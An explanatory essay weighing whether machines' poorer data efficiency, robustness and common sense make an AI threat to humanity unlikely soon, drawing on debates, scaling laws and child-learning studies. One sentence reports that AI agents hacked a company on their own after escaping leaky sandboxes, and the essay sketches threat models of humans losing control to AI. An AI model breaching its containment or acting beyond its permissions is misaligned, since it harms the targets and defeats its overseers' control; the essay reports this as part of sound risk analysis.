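# Will the gap between machine and human learning close soon enough to make AI a threat to humanity?

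## The argument, its history and the terms it uses

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems have long been worse learners than people. A child picks up a new word after hearing it a few times, adapts to an unfamiliar house, and knows without being taught that a dropped cup falls. Machines have usually needed enormous amounts of data to perform well, and have often failed when conditions changed. Some researchers take this as a reason to think AI will not endanger humanity any time soon. Others reply that machines are catching up quickly, or that an AI could be dangerous without learning the way people do.

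Written out in steps, the doubters' argument runs like this:

1. An AI that threatens humanity would have to learn and cope about as well as people do.
2. Machines fall far short of people in data efficiency, robustness and common sense.
3. Progress on these is slow.

Therefore a near-term threat to humanity from AI is unlikely.

"Threat to humanity" here means extinction or a permanent loss of human control, and "near-term" means by about 2030. A medical program that kills patients through bad advice does serious harm, but it isn't a threat in this sense. Humans could lose control without being attacked. In 2023, the physicist Max Tegmark told The Hub, a Canadian outlet, that companies, armies and governments that hand their decisions to AI could outcompete those that refuse, until people no longer run anything that matters.

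All three premises need testing. Testing premise 2 means comparing current machines with people, and testing premise 3 means making the same comparisons over several years. Premise 1 is harder to test because it depends on what an AI would actually have to do to be a threat. If premise 1 is false, the conclusion doesn't follow even if premises 2 and 3 are true. Premise 3 also assumes that progress that has been slow will stay slow. The usual reason for doubting this is automated AI research, in which AI systems improve AI systems. Many writers call its self-reinforcing form recursive self-improvement.

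### The three parts of the learning gap

Data efficiency, which many sources call sample efficiency, is how little data or practice a learner needs to reach a given level of skill. Driving is the usual example. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern neural networks, asked in dig.watch's *Fireside Conversation* (2026) why no car can teach itself to drive in 20 hours of practice, as a 17-year-old can.

Robustness is the ability to maintain performance when conditions are unfamiliar, slightly altered or chosen by an opponent. If the same 17-year-old drives a rented car at night, in rain, with the indicator on the unfamiliar side of the wheel, the new driver will switch on the wipers by mistake a couple of times but still get home.

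Common sense is the everyday knowledge of objects, people and causes that adults use without being taught the specific task. For example, a driver who sees a ball roll into the road brakes because a child may run after it.

The learning gap is how far machines fall short of people in all of these taken together. A machine can fall short in one but not another. It might need a vast amount of practice and then be very hard to fool, or it might learn quickly and still fall for a simple trick.

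### How a language model learns, and how a child does

The dispute today centres on language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT. Their training begins with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text. A token is the unit of text the model reads, on average somewhat shorter than a word. The model is a neural network, in effect a huge formula with adjustable numbers called parameters. Given a stretch of text, it calculates a probability for every token that could come next. The training program then shifts each parameter slightly in whichever direction would have made the actual next token more probable, and repeats this step through the whole body of text.

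Developers track pretraining with the pretraining loss, which measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen. The loss is usually the average of −log *p* over all the tokens in that text, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. The value of −log *p* is 0.69 for a token the model gave a probability of one half, and 4.6 for one it gave a probability of one in a hundred.

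After pretraining, a model can continue text but does not reliably answer questions or complete tasks. Developers therefore train it further, first on examples of good answers and then by reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward. For example, the model attempts a programming problem many times, and a checker runs each program to see whether it works. Training then makes the steps in the successful attempts more likely.

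A model's parameters normally stay fixed after release. The model can still learn a task from instructions and examples in its input, which is called in-context learning, but this does not change the parameters. Some of what it learns may be saved in notes by the harness, the software that feeds the model inputs, stores its notes and carries out its actions. Continual learning means continuing to learn after deployment and retaining the results, which people do every day without trying.

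Children learn differently from machines. At an AI summit in India, LeCun said that babies spend their first months mostly watching, then learn by interacting with things, and so build mental models that let them handle unfamiliar situations, according to dig.watch's transcript. AI researchers call the machine counterpart a world model, a learned model of how an environment responds to actions, in which an agent can plan or practise. Melanie Mitchell, who studies AI and cognition at the Santa Fe Institute, told The Hub that people intervene in the world from infancy to see how it works, and that much of what they learn is never written down, so a model trained passively on text cannot pick it up. The contrast has weakened since 2023, because reinforcement learning lets a model act, fail and try again, though mostly inside software.

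Every learner, including a child, has a prior, which is whatever it already knows or assumes before it meets a new task. Much of the dispute about data efficiency is about how much of the human advantage comes from the prior and how much from a better way of learning.

### From the child-machine to the Munk Debate

*Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (Lake, Ullman and colleagues, 2016) recalls that in 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing suspected it would be easier to build a child-machine and educate it than to reproduce an adult mind. He pictured the child's mind as a notebook full of blank sheets. Tegmark told The Hub that in 1951 Turing wrote that people would most likely lose control to machines gradually.

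Lake and colleagues, who are cognitive scientists, think it is wrong to compare a child's mind to a blank notebook. Infants understand that objects persist and are solid, and that other people have goals, and this knowledge speeds up their later learning. People also learn more from fewer examples than machines do. After seeing an unfamiliar handwritten letter once, a person can recognise it in someone else's handwriting, break it into strokes and make up new letters in the same style.

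Their best-known comparison uses Frostbite, an Atari game in which the player hops between moving ice floes to build an igloo. A 2015 system, the Deep Q-Network (DQN), learned the game from only the screen image and the score. It played for almost 500 times as long as a professional gamer had practised, but did less than a tenth as well. Two of the paper's authors watched two minutes of expert play on video, practised for twenty minutes at most, and matched or beat the professional's score. Their trial was informal and they had a stake in the result, but the difference is so large that this hardly matters. Later versions of the network nearly equalled the professional's score, but still needed far more play. Lake and colleagues also expected the DQN to fail badly if someone changed the colours on the screen, or changed the goal to beating a friend by only a little to avoid embarrassing them,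 whereas a person can adapt to either change at once.

One reviewer objected that the comparison was unfair because the human player has years of experience with other problems, while the DQN starts from nothing. Lake and colleagues agreed, and replied that this was their point: "People never start completely from scratch". The exchange matters more now because pretrained language models don't start from scratch either.

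So the paper is good evidence for premise 2 as of 2016, but it doesn't support premise 1. Lake and colleagues wrote that their article has little bearing on AI that isn't designed to imitate people, and they quoted a textbook remark that artificial flight succeeded once inventors stopped imitating birds. They also thought future neural networks might well acquire the abilities they found missing.

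The Edinburgh computer scientist Alan Bundy (2017) argued explicitly that machines lack common sense and so there is no need to worry now. His viewpoint, *Smart Machines Are Not a Threat to Humanity*, appeared in the computing magazine *Communications of the ACM* in February 2017. Bundy called the singularity, the supposed point at which AI overtakes human intelligence, "ill conceived" because it treats intelligence as a single scale, like IQ, which AI is steadily climbing. He thought that there are many kinds of intelligence, and that AI systems are superb in very narrow areas and useless elsewhere. The chess computer Deep Blue, for example, beat the world champion but could not move its own pieces. General AI would need common-sense reasoning, where Bundy thought many problems looked intractable, and he saw no reason to expect faster progress than in the previous sixty years. He did not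 rule out general AI in principle, but he thought the threat "very remote".

Bundy's examples are dated. Each system he listed did one thing, whereas even LeCun, a sceptic of language models, talks in the dig.watch transcript of February 2026 about AI that passes the bar exam and wins mathematics olympiads. A bigger problem for the argument is that Bundy himself rejected premise 1 as it stands. He thought a threat from machines that are too clever was remote, but that dumb machines could threaten humanity if people were stupid enough to let one launch weapons of mass destruction by itself. His example was the American missile-defence plan of 1983, which would have had to react within seconds, leaving no time for a human check. A moonrise and a flock of geese had already set off earlier warning systems.

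In the same issue, Dubhashi and Lappin made a related argument. They said that faster chips do not by themselves produce cleverer programs, that the recent advances had come in narrow tasks with plenty of labelled data, and that progress in AI comes in irregular and often unexpected bursts. They judged the chance of superintelligent machines to be exceedingly small for the foreseeable future. But irregular progress is poor support for that judgement, because if breakthroughs come without warning, a slow decade is little guide to the next one.

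The dispute was the subject of a public Munk Debate in Toronto on June 22, 2023. Tegmark and Yoshua Bengio argued for the motion that "AI research and development poses an existential threat", and LeCun and Mitchell argued against it. Bengio had shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with LeCun and Geoffrey Hinton. The organiser's page, Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023), lists a 3% swing and a win for the opponents.

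That win means less than it seems to. The side that shifts votes towards its position wins, and support for the motion fell only from 67% to 64%, according to the corrected figures in the comments on a post by von Wendt (2023), *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk*. The voting system had also broken down, so the audience had to email their final votes, and nobody knows how many did. Von Wendt, who admits to being heavily biased towards Bengio's side, concedes that the shift could be random error. The motion also set no date, so someone who expected a catastrophe in 2090 should have voted for it.

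### Who doubts the threat and who doubts only the date

LeCun doubts the threat. He does not doubt that the machines will come. He told The Hub before the debate that safe AI is an engineering problem like safe turbojets, that machines will have no drive to dominate unless someone builds it in, and that if engineers cannot make such systems safe they will not build them. At the Indian summit in February 2026, by the dig.watch transcript, he said that AI surpassing people in every domain "will happen at some point", though possibly not in his lifetime. He regards language models as a dead end and left Meta to build world models at a new company, AMI Labs, as Dina (2026) reports in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*. (In 2023 he bet that models of the current type would disappear within five years. The bet has about eighteen months to run.)

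In October 2026, LeCun was still not worried "at all" about human extinction, according to *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026). OpenAI's agents had hacked the AI company Hugging Face on their own that July, which LeCun blamed on leaky sandboxes, the sealed environments that were supposed to contain the agents.

Most of this has nothing to do with the learning gap, and LeCun could still say nearly all of it if machines learned as well as people. A critic would then have to question whether engineers know how to make a very capable machine obedient, and whether every company would hold back if they didn't. LeCun came closer to addressing the argument's premises at a press event in Seoul on October 12, which the Korean journalist 박 (2026) covered in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*. He said that current AI is not smart enough to control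 humanity, and that outside mathematics and software development it only reproduces what people already know. Those exceptions are awkward for premise 3, since mathematics and software make up much of AI research.

Mitchell's position in 2023 was closer to the whole argument. She told The Hub that language models lack the knowledge people get from living in the world, have no desires of their own, and will not become capable and autonomous enough to replace people in the near future. She declined to guess about AI in 500 years. But she also had a reason for doubting the threat that does not depend on how machines learn. She argued that modern society has many layers of protection against shocks, and that even malicious people using AI, the one danger she found plausible, would have to get through all of them.

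A former OpenAI and Anthropic employee said on television that humanity might be gone in five years. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a critic of neural networks since the 1990s, replied in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026) that nobody needs to worry about that scenario, though he insisted that AI is already doing harm and that many of its risks are real. A few weeks later he warned that AI will cost lives and that self-regulation will not prevent it, as Moriarty (2026) reports in *AI expert Gary Marcus warns 'reckless' technology could lead to deaths*. The two positions are consistent because AI could cost lives without causing extinction. His dismissal of "end-of-the-world fantasies" suggests that his doubts go beyond the timing, but rejecting the five-year prediction does not commit him to a view about later decades.

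Bengio accepts premise 2 and rejects the conclusion. He told The Hub in 2023 that AI systems still lacked deliberate reasoning, the kind people use when they think before speaking, and that researchers might find the missing ingredients in a few years or in decades. He would have worried even if it took twenty years, because preparing takes so long. He also expected machine intelligence to be quite unlike human intelligence, and considered this a danger because people would find the machines' behavior harder to predict. He still seems to be worried. Forlini wrote in October 2026 that, of the three researchers who shared the Turing Award, only LeCun is not deeply concerned.

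## How much data people and machines learn from

Premise 2 looks strongest on data efficiency, because the totals are so lopsided. Suppose a person hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour. Eighteen years at sixteen waking hours a day come to about 105,000 hours, so an eighteen-year-old has met roughly 200 million words. The largest language models train on somewhere between tens and hundreds of trillions of tokens. At 10 trillion tokens the model has had 50,000 times as much text as the teenager, and at 100 trillion it has had 500,000 times as much. (Tokens are a little shorter than words, which lowers both ratios by about a quarter. Nothing below depends on it.)

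In *The data black hole at the center of AI* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel starts from the same figures and calls the difference "close to a million fold". That would take 200 trillion tokens, the top of the range. Other counts are similar. *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) gives 100 million words for a 13-year-old and 15 trillion tokens for Llama 3, a language model from Meta. That is a ratio of 150,000, or more than five orders of magnitude, although the paper describes it as three to four. *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (2024), the report on a contest to train language models on child-sized amounts of text, puts the difference at five to six orders of magnitude.

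But a fair test of data efficiency needs learners who reach the same level of skill, and a frontier model and a teenager end up with different skills. The model knows dozens of languages, most programming languages and a good deal of law and medicine. Some of its trillions of training tokens were used to learn things no teenager knows, so the raw ratio overstates how inefficiently it learns.

### Driving and StarCraft

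Driving avoids this problem because people and machines are learning the same skill. A teenager needs about 20 hours of practice. Tesla's customers have driven about 10 billion miles with its driver-assistance software. At 30 miles an hour, that is about 330 million hours, or about 17 million times the teenager's practice.

But the teenager has also spent 16 years learning how objects move and what pedestrians do. Patel accepts this and still puts the difference at three to four orders of magnitude. His estimate is right for Tesla: 16 years of waking life is about 93,000 hours, and the fleet has driven for some 3,600 times as long. Waymo's cars have driven around 200 million miles without a driver on public roads, which took only about 70 times as long as the teenager's waking life, though Waymo also trains on billions of simulated miles. Both ratios overstate the training data, because a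 company doesn't train on every mile its cars drive. Counting childhood lowers the Tesla ratio from 17 million to a few thousand.

The gap remains even when childhood experience is counted. If general experience were all that mattered, someone could give a standard learning program 16 years' worth of videos, games and books, then 20 hours of driving practice, and it would drive competently. Nobody has managed this, though it would have been much easier than what Waymo and Tesla did.

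The gap is even wider in the strategy game StarCraft II. A person can become competitive in well under a year. AlphaStar, the DeepMind system that reached the game's Grandmaster level in 2019, first imitated 971,000 human games, or about 18 years of play at ten minutes per game. It then played against versions of itself for 44 days on many machines at once, for a total of around 13,300 years of play. But AlphaStar began as a blank network and had to learn from recorded games and its own play what any new player already knows about armies, maps and running out of money, so the comparison is a poor measure of the learning method by itself.

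Patel's robot example is better. A person can learn to steer an unfamiliar robot arm by remote control within hours, but as of June 2026, millions of hours of recorded demonstrations had not produced robots that could do complex, open-ended work. The person and the machine use the same arm, so the hardware can't be holding the machine back.

### What the senses add

Children don't learn from words alone. LeCun made the best-known version of this objection in March 2024. According to the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, he estimated that the optic nerve carries about 20 megabytes a second, so a four-year-old has taken in 10<sup>15</sup> bytes. He compared this with 2 × 10<sup>13</sup> bytes of text for a language model. If he is right, the child has had fifty times as much data as the machine, rather than less.

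The estimate assumes that each of two million nerve fibres carries 10 bytes, or 80 bits, a second. Koch, McLean and colleagues (2006), in *How Much the Eye Tells the Brain*, measured the rate in guinea pigs. They showed natural moving scenes to the retinas, recorded from the cells whose fibres form the optic nerve, and found that each cell sent an average of 6 to 13 bits a second, depending on its type. A human eye has about a million such cells, so it would send roughly 10 million bits a second. The second eye adds perhaps a fifth to that, because it sees mostly the same scene.

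With these corrections, a child takes in about 2.4 × 10<sup>15</sup> bits by the age of 12. Developers report training the largest open models on about 40 trillion tokens of text. Assuming four characters per token and, because text is fairly predictable, one bit of information per character, that is 1.6 × 10<sup>14</sup> bits. The child takes in 15 times as much. LeCun has also lowered his estimate. The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT* reports that in July 2026 he put the four-year-old's intake at about 10<sup>14</sup> bytes, a tenth of his earlier figure and very close to what the guinea-pig rate implies.

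Even the factor of 15 is uncertain. Koch and colleagues treated every cell as independent, although neighbouring cells send some of the same information. *Artificial Visual Information Produced by Retinal Prostheses* lists other measurements, from about 2 bits a second per cell in rabbits shown flashing spots to 21 in guinea pigs. Where the rate is measured matters far more. *On the molecular basis of enduring memory in neurons* cites an estimate of 1.6 billion bits a second at the light receptors of one eye, while *The restless brain* puts the flow at a million bits a second leaving the retina and only 10,000 reaching the main input layer of the visual cortex. The table applies each rate to the same 12 years and the same 40 trillion tokens.

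| Point of measurement | Bits per second | Child's total by 12, relative to the text |
|---|---|---|
| Light receptors of one eye | 1.6 billion | 2,000 times as much |
| Optic nerves, LeCun's 2024 rate | 160 million | 200 times as much |
| Optic nerves, rate from Koch and colleagues | 12 million | 15 times as much |
| Optic nerves, *The restless brain* | 1 million | about the same |
| Input layer of the visual cortex | 10,000 | about an eightieth |

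So estimates of the child's raw data range from modest to enormous, and nobody can say which figure to compare with tokens. Counting images gives another answer. *The developmental trajectory of object recognition robustness* (2022) uses how often the eyes come to rest on something new to estimate that a five-year-old has seen between about 10 and 85 million images. One of the image-recognition networks in the same study trained on nearly a billion, which is 12 to 90 times as many. That difference is real, but far smaller than 50,000 times.

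Patel answers the argument from the senses by saying that people born blind or deaf are as intelligent as anyone else. This is a strong reply to any argument based on the number of bits, because vision supplies nearly all of them and blind children learn without it. It is weaker against the idea that children learn by acting on the world, since a blind child still handles objects, moves about and talks to people. Patel adds that deaf people who rely on signing and reading take in far fewer than 200 million words. That seems doubtful, because sign languages are full languages and a child in a signing family sees one all day.

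A more direct test is to give a machine the kind of data a child gets. Two groups did this in 2026, both using BabyView, a collection of video that young children recorded with head-mounted cameras.

*Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners* (Aw, Kotar and colleagues, 2026) used 868 hours of children's video, about three months of waking experience. The network sees one frame in full and a tenth of another frame from a fraction of a second later, and has to fill in the rest, which it can only do by working out what moved. The researchers then extract information from the trained network by changing its input slightly. To find an object's edges, for instance, they shift one small patch of the object and see which other pixels the network predicts will move with it. The network rivalled systems trained on human-labelled data at tracking motion and picking out objects,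 and it judged which of two points was farther away with over 90% accuracy. A version trained on 132 hours of a single child's video did about as well on most tasks. Similarly, *Are Vision Transformers More Data Hungry Than Newborn Visual Systems?* (2023) found that networks could learn to recognise objects from the same impoverished visual world as newborn chicks, even one containing a single object. That study matched the chicks' surroundings but not the number of images, so it can't give a ratio of machine to animal data.

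Words were harder for models to learn. In *EgoBabyVLM*, Lin, Rust and colleagues (2026) trained two standard kinds of vision-and-language model on the BabyView recordings, including 673 hours of speech, and tested whether the models could match words and simple sentences to pictures. Both scored near chance. When trained on a comparable amount of captioned photographs, the same designs did nearly as well as a widely used web-trained model. The recordings are harder to learn from because people rarely describe what a child is looking at. On a scale from 0 to 1 for how much better the real pairings of words and images match than shuffled ones, the captioned photographs scored 0.92 and the children's recordings 0.01. Children learn to talk from this kind of experience. A toddler has had several times more than 863 hours of it, so the comparison is not quite even, but the models still fell far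 short of what a toddler can do.

Machines seem able to learn basic vision from the data a child gets if someone designs the learning task well. The design matters a lot. V-JEPA2, a video model of the type LeCun favours, scored almost perfectly on a simple physics test after its usual training but did clearly worse when trained on the BabyView video. Nobody has yet found a design that does this for language.

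### What evolution could have supplied

Babies may have a head start on learning from hundreds of millions of years of evolution. If so, pretraining only makes up for machines' lack of that head start.

The genome limits how much evolution can have passed on. It has about 3 billion base pairs, each of which is one of four possibilities and so holds 2 bits, for a total of 750 megabytes. Patel says 3 gigabytes, which assumes a byte per base pair. The smaller, correct figure helps his case. He puts a frontier model at around 5 trillion parameters, which at one byte each is over 6,000 times the capacity of the genome. The brain has about 100 trillion connections between nerve cells, and the genome is too small to list even a thousandth of them. Adults must therefore have acquired their detailed knowledge since birth.

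That rules out inherited knowledge on the scale of a trained model, but not a good prior, which may need very little space. An instruction to attend to faces, or to expect solid things to stay solid, could greatly reduce the number of examples a child needs. The core of a program that trains a language model can fit in a few hundred lines, which is far less than 750 megabytes. Patel suggests that evolution found good settings for the learning process and good goals for it to pursue, while the learning itself happens within a lifetime. If so, evolution explains why people need less data, but the difference remains, and engineers would still have to find such settings and goals for machines.

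### A game without its clues

Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, tried to measure how much of the human advantage in a new task comes from what people already know. They built a simple platform game in which the player has to fetch a key and reach a door, climbing ladders and avoiding spikes and angry pink creatures. Players got no instructions. To keep players from using what they already knew, the researchers changed how things looked without changing the layout, the goal or the shortest route. They recruited 120 new people online for each version.

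| Change to the game | Average time, minutes | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Ladders need a zigzag of key presses | 3.6 | 6 |
| Objects and ladders become plain coloured blocks | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| Empty space has textures that look like platforms and ladders | 4.7 | 10.7 |
| Objects have misleading looks, such as coins for enemies | 6.1 | 13.7 |
| As with the textures, and no two platforms or ladders look alike | 7.6 | 14.8 |
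| Plain blocks sit among many decoy blocks | 7.7 | 20.2 |
| All these visual clues to objects go at once | over 20 | 40 |

In the original game, nearly everyone went for the key before the door. When both were plain blocks, only 42 of 120 people did. Rotating the screen so that things fell sideways, or reversing the arrow keys, raised the time to finish to about 3 minutes. In the hardest version, people wandered almost at random, and many said they could finish only by memorising the course. So many gave up that the researchers more than doubled the pay, which suggests that the 20-minute average makes people look faster than they are.

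The machine learner could not solve this game, so Dubey and colleagues gave it a smaller one. The learner was a reinforcement-learning program with a built-in reward for curiosity and no prior knowledge of games. Plain blocks, decoys and confusing backgrounds made no significant difference. It slowed down only when things that worked alike no longer looked alike, which nearly doubled the number of steps it needed. The researchers think this is because its type of network has one built-in assumption, that similar-looking things behave similarly.

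This is good evidence that priors matter, but the measured effect is too small to close the gap, though people often cite it as if it did. On the small game, people needed about 3,000 key presses and the machine about 4 million, a ratio of 1,300. When the researchers redrew the game to hide its meaning, people needed 6,500 and the machine still needed about 4 million, which lowered the ratio to about 600. In the larger game, removing all the clues slowed people by a factor of about eleven, which also would not have closed a gap of 1,300. A defender of the machines can fairly answer that the players still knew a lot, including that games have goals, that objects persist, and that pressing left usually moves you left. No experiment can remove all of an adult's prior knowledge, so this one shows that priors account for at least a factor of ten, but not how much more they explain.

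Priors can also hurt performance. In another small game with a visible princess and hidden rewards, all the human players headed straight for the princess. A program that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward as they did.

### Learning one more skill

The fairest comparison is of how much data an adult who has finished school and a language model that has finished pretraining each need to learn one more thing. Evolution, childhood and the senses then don't explain much of the difference, because the model also starts with broad prior knowledge.

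Patel thinks machines still need far more data than people do. Someone who can already program doesn't need a hundred professors to learn another programming language, but he writes that AI companies hire at least hundreds of experts for each skill they want a model to have, even polishing Word documents. These experts write sample answers, marking schemes and explanations. A student might try a textbook problem once or twice, while a model in reinforcement learning attempts each task hundreds or thousands of times and gets far more tasks. In LeCun and Manyika (2026), *Learning Abstractions*, LeCun also complains that expert-written answers become "ridiculously expensive" as the range of questions grows, and that there are always more questions that nobody thought to cover. But he says in the same conversation that pretraining should put a model in a good position to learn from a small amount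 of experimental data.

There are two reasons not to read Patel's figures as a measurement of how much data models need. First, companies buy data to make their models as good and reliable as they can, and nobody has much reason to find out how little data would be enough, especially when one trained model can serve millions of users. Second, the model itself makes most of the thousands of attempts, and a student who works on a problem for an evening also makes many attempts that nobody counts.

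Models can also pick up an unfamiliar notation from a single example in their input, but they don't retain it. Even allowing for all the objections, models need more examples than people do to acquire lasting, dependable skills, even after broad training, and they fail to learn language from what a child sees and hears. On Patel's evidence, the gap in acquiring skills is probably a factor of hundreds. That is large enough for premise 2 to hold for data efficiency, but it is thousands of times smaller than a million.

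## Why machines need more data, and what would reduce it

Researchers have offered four main explanations for the gap in data efficiency. Today's models may be too small, or they may have no usable world model to practise in. Developers may have settled on training methods that suit abundant text, and machines may lack the innate rewards that steer a child's learning. The size explanation is the easiest to check because there is a formula for it.

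### What a bigger model would save

In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 language models of different sizes on different amounts of text, and fitted a formula to their pretraining losses. It is known as the Chinchilla scaling law, after a model the same group built:

L(N, D) = E + A/N<sup>α</sup> + B/D<sup>β</sup>

L is the pretraining loss, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that remains however large the model and its training data are, because nobody can predict every next word of a text. A/N<sup>α</sup> is the extra loss from the model being too small, and B/D<sup>β</sup> is the extra loss from training on too little data. A and B set the scale of these two terms, and α and β set how quickly they shrink as N and D grow.

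Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the training runs from a published graph and found that the original constants fitted them poorly. Hoffmann and colleagues had rounded the published constants too much, and their fitting program had stopped too early. The corrected values are E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2,085, α = 0.348 and β = 0.366.

The Chinchilla model has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, or 20 per parameter. With the corrected constants, the size term is 0.081 and the data term is 0.075, for a total loss of about 1.97. If the model were infinitely large, the size term would vanish, and the data term could grow to 0.157 without raising the loss. It reaches that value at about 190 billion tokens. So an infinitely large Chinchilla could match the real one's loss with about a seventh of the text, which is still several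 hundred times what an eighteen-year-old has encountered.

The same reasoning works for any model that makes the best use of its compute, meaning the total amount of calculation spent on training. Compute is roughly 6ND, so a developer with a fixed budget has to trade size against text. The best split is the point where 1% more parameters lowers the loss by as much as 1% more tokens:

αA/N<sup>α</sup> = βB/D<sup>β</sup>

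At that point the size term is β/α times the data term, and the two together are (1 + β/α) times the data term. An infinitely large model has only a data term, so it can let that term grow by this factor. It therefore needs less data by a factor of

(1 + β/α)<sup>1/β</sup>

With the original constants, this is 1.84 to the power 3.51, or 8.5. With the corrected ones, it is 2.05 to the power 2.73, or 7.1.

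Many models don't start from the best split, because a small model is cheaper to run and developers often train it for much longer than the formula recommends. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) puts current practice at up to 2,000 tokens per parameter, 100 times Chinchilla's 20. For a model trained on *k* times the optimal data for its size, the factor becomes (1 + (β/α)*k*<sup>β</sup>)<sup>1/β</sup>. The table gives this factor for four sets of exponents. The third set comes from *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026), which refits the Chinchilla runs. The fourth comes from *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis, 2026), which uses new runs with models of up to 600 million parameters.

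| Exponents from | α | β | Saving from the optimal split | Saving from 100 times the optimal data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Chinchilla fit | 0.339 | 0.285 | 8.5 times | 144 times |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 0.348 | 0.366 | 7.1 times | 179 times |
| *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* | 0.351 | 0.459 | 6.2 times | 217 times |
| Qin and colleagues | 0.283 | 0.435 | 8.5 times | 326 times |

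Patel claims in *The data black hole at the center of AI* that even infinitely many parameters would reduce the data a model needs by only about 10 times, and that different constants wouldn't change this much. He is right about frontier models, though 10 is a slight overestimate. By his figures, such a model has about 5 trillion parameters and trains on roughly 100 trillion tokens, or about 20 tokens per parameter. The savings of 100 times or more are for small models, and most of each saving comes from undoing the overtraining. On the first two fits, a compute-optimal model with the same loss would need 17 to 25 times less data than the overtrained one. Making that model infinitely large would reduce the data by only another 7 or 8 times.

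So scale alone can't close a 50,000-fold or million-fold gap in reading. The gap in learning one more skill is smaller, probably a factor of hundreds, but the formula doesn't show whether scale could close it, because it predicts the average loss over all kinds of text, not individual skills.

Extrapolating to infinity is also risky. The formula adds the size and data terms as if they were independent. *Skaling* (2026) tested a law in which they interact, and on one large set of training runs that law predicted the losses of bigger models with about a third of the error. Besiroglu and colleagues also left out five runs with fewer than 0.4 tokens per parameter because the formula fitted them badly. Those models did much worse than others with similar compute. A giant model trained on very little text would fall in that range, so with ordinary training the true saving could well be below 8.

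### The brain as a very large model

People may be able to learn from little text because the brain is a very large network. It has roughly 150 trillion synapses, the connections between nerve cells, according to the LessWrong essay *Dissolving the Deep Learning Sample Efficiency Gap* (2026). If each synapse counts as one parameter, the brain is 30 times the size of Patel's frontier model. According to the Chinchilla formula, a compute-optimal model made 30 times larger would need a fifth to a quarter as much text to reach the same loss.

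Counting a synapse as one parameter is a guess that could be too high or too low. The essay cites a 2021 study in which an artificial network needed five to eight layers to imitate a single nerve cell from the cortex, which suggests that counting synapses this way understates the brain's equivalent number of parameters. But much of what goes on in a cell may do nothing useful. Steven Byrnes, who researches the safety of brain-like AI, compares the cell to a transistor, which takes 22 parameters to describe physically, although only whether it is on or off matters for computing. The uncertainty hardly matters for Patel's argument, because even if every synapse were worth a million parameters, the formula would give a saving of at most about 8.

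The formula can't rule out that very large networks behave differently when trained on very little text. An eighteen-year-old has encountered about one word per million synapses, and none of the training runs behind these fits comes close to a ratio that low.

Model size could matter more in cars. According to the essay, Tesla's Hardware 4 computer has 16 gigabytes of memory, which leaves room for about 32 billion parameters at 4 bits each. The brain has almost 5,000 times as many synapses. A driving network therefore has to make up for its small size with huge amounts of data, as in the last column of the table. If driving followed a similar law, the small computer could account for a factor of 100 or more of the few-thousand-fold difference in data between Tesla's fleet and a teenager. That is speculative, because the exponents come from models trained on text. A company could also train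 an enormous network in a data centre, even one that would never fit in a car, and show that it learns to drive in 20 hours, but no company has done so.

### Practising inside a learned simulation

A chess player can try out a move in their head before making it. Most reinforcement learning does nothing like this, so each lesson requires a real attempt. If a program also learns a world model, it can make most of its attempts in the model and use real ones to check that the model is right.

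*EfficientZero V2* (Wang, Liu et al., 2024) describes a game player of this kind. One network compresses the screen into a list of numbers. A second takes those numbers and a possible action, and predicts the next list and the points the action will earn. A third suggests promising actions, and a fourth estimates how many points will follow later. Before each move, the program picks a handful of actions, uses the networks to predict a few steps ahead for each, drops the weaker ones, and searches the rest further. It then plays the best move it found in the real game. The program uses what actually happens to correct the prediction network, and the result of the search to train the network that suggests actions. It also goes back over its old games with the improved networks, so it can learn from the same experience more than once.

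The test was Atari 100k, a set of 26 games in which the learner gets 100,000 decisions per game, or about two hours of play. On a scale where random play scores 0 and a human player scores 1, the program's median was 1.29. It beat the human on 15 of the 26 games. A few very large wins inflated the mean to 2.43. In Breakout, for example, the program scored 400 and the human 30.5.

The program lost to the human by similarly wide margins in other games. In Private Eye, a detective game with rare rewards, it scored 99.8, compared with 24.9 for random play and 69,571 for the human. In Freeway, where the player guides a chicken across a busy road, it scored zero. In Frostbite it reached only about a quarter of the human score, but that was well above what the DQN managed with hundreds of times as much play.

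A world model seems to remove most of the gap in games where points come often, but not in games where the player has to guess what is worth trying. People guess well because they know what keys, doors and ladders are for. The program starts with no knowledge, so a median above the human score is remarkable.

Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, took the idea further with Dreamer 4, which learned to find diamonds in the building game Minecraft without ever playing the game during training. It had 2,541 hours of recorded human play, with video and the players' mouse and keyboard actions. First, a network learned to predict the next frame of video from the previous frames and the action. Next, the researchers trained it to predict what the human players would do and whether a task had succeeded. Then it practised:

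1. The software picks a moment from the recordings as a starting point.
2. The policy, the part of the system that chooses actions, chooses one.
3. The world model generates what the player would see next.
4. Another part of the network estimates the reward, and a further one the rewards still to come.
5. After repeating steps 2 to 4 for a stretch of imagined play, training makes actions that turned out better than expected more likely and the others less likely. A penalty keeps the policy from straying too far from what human players do.

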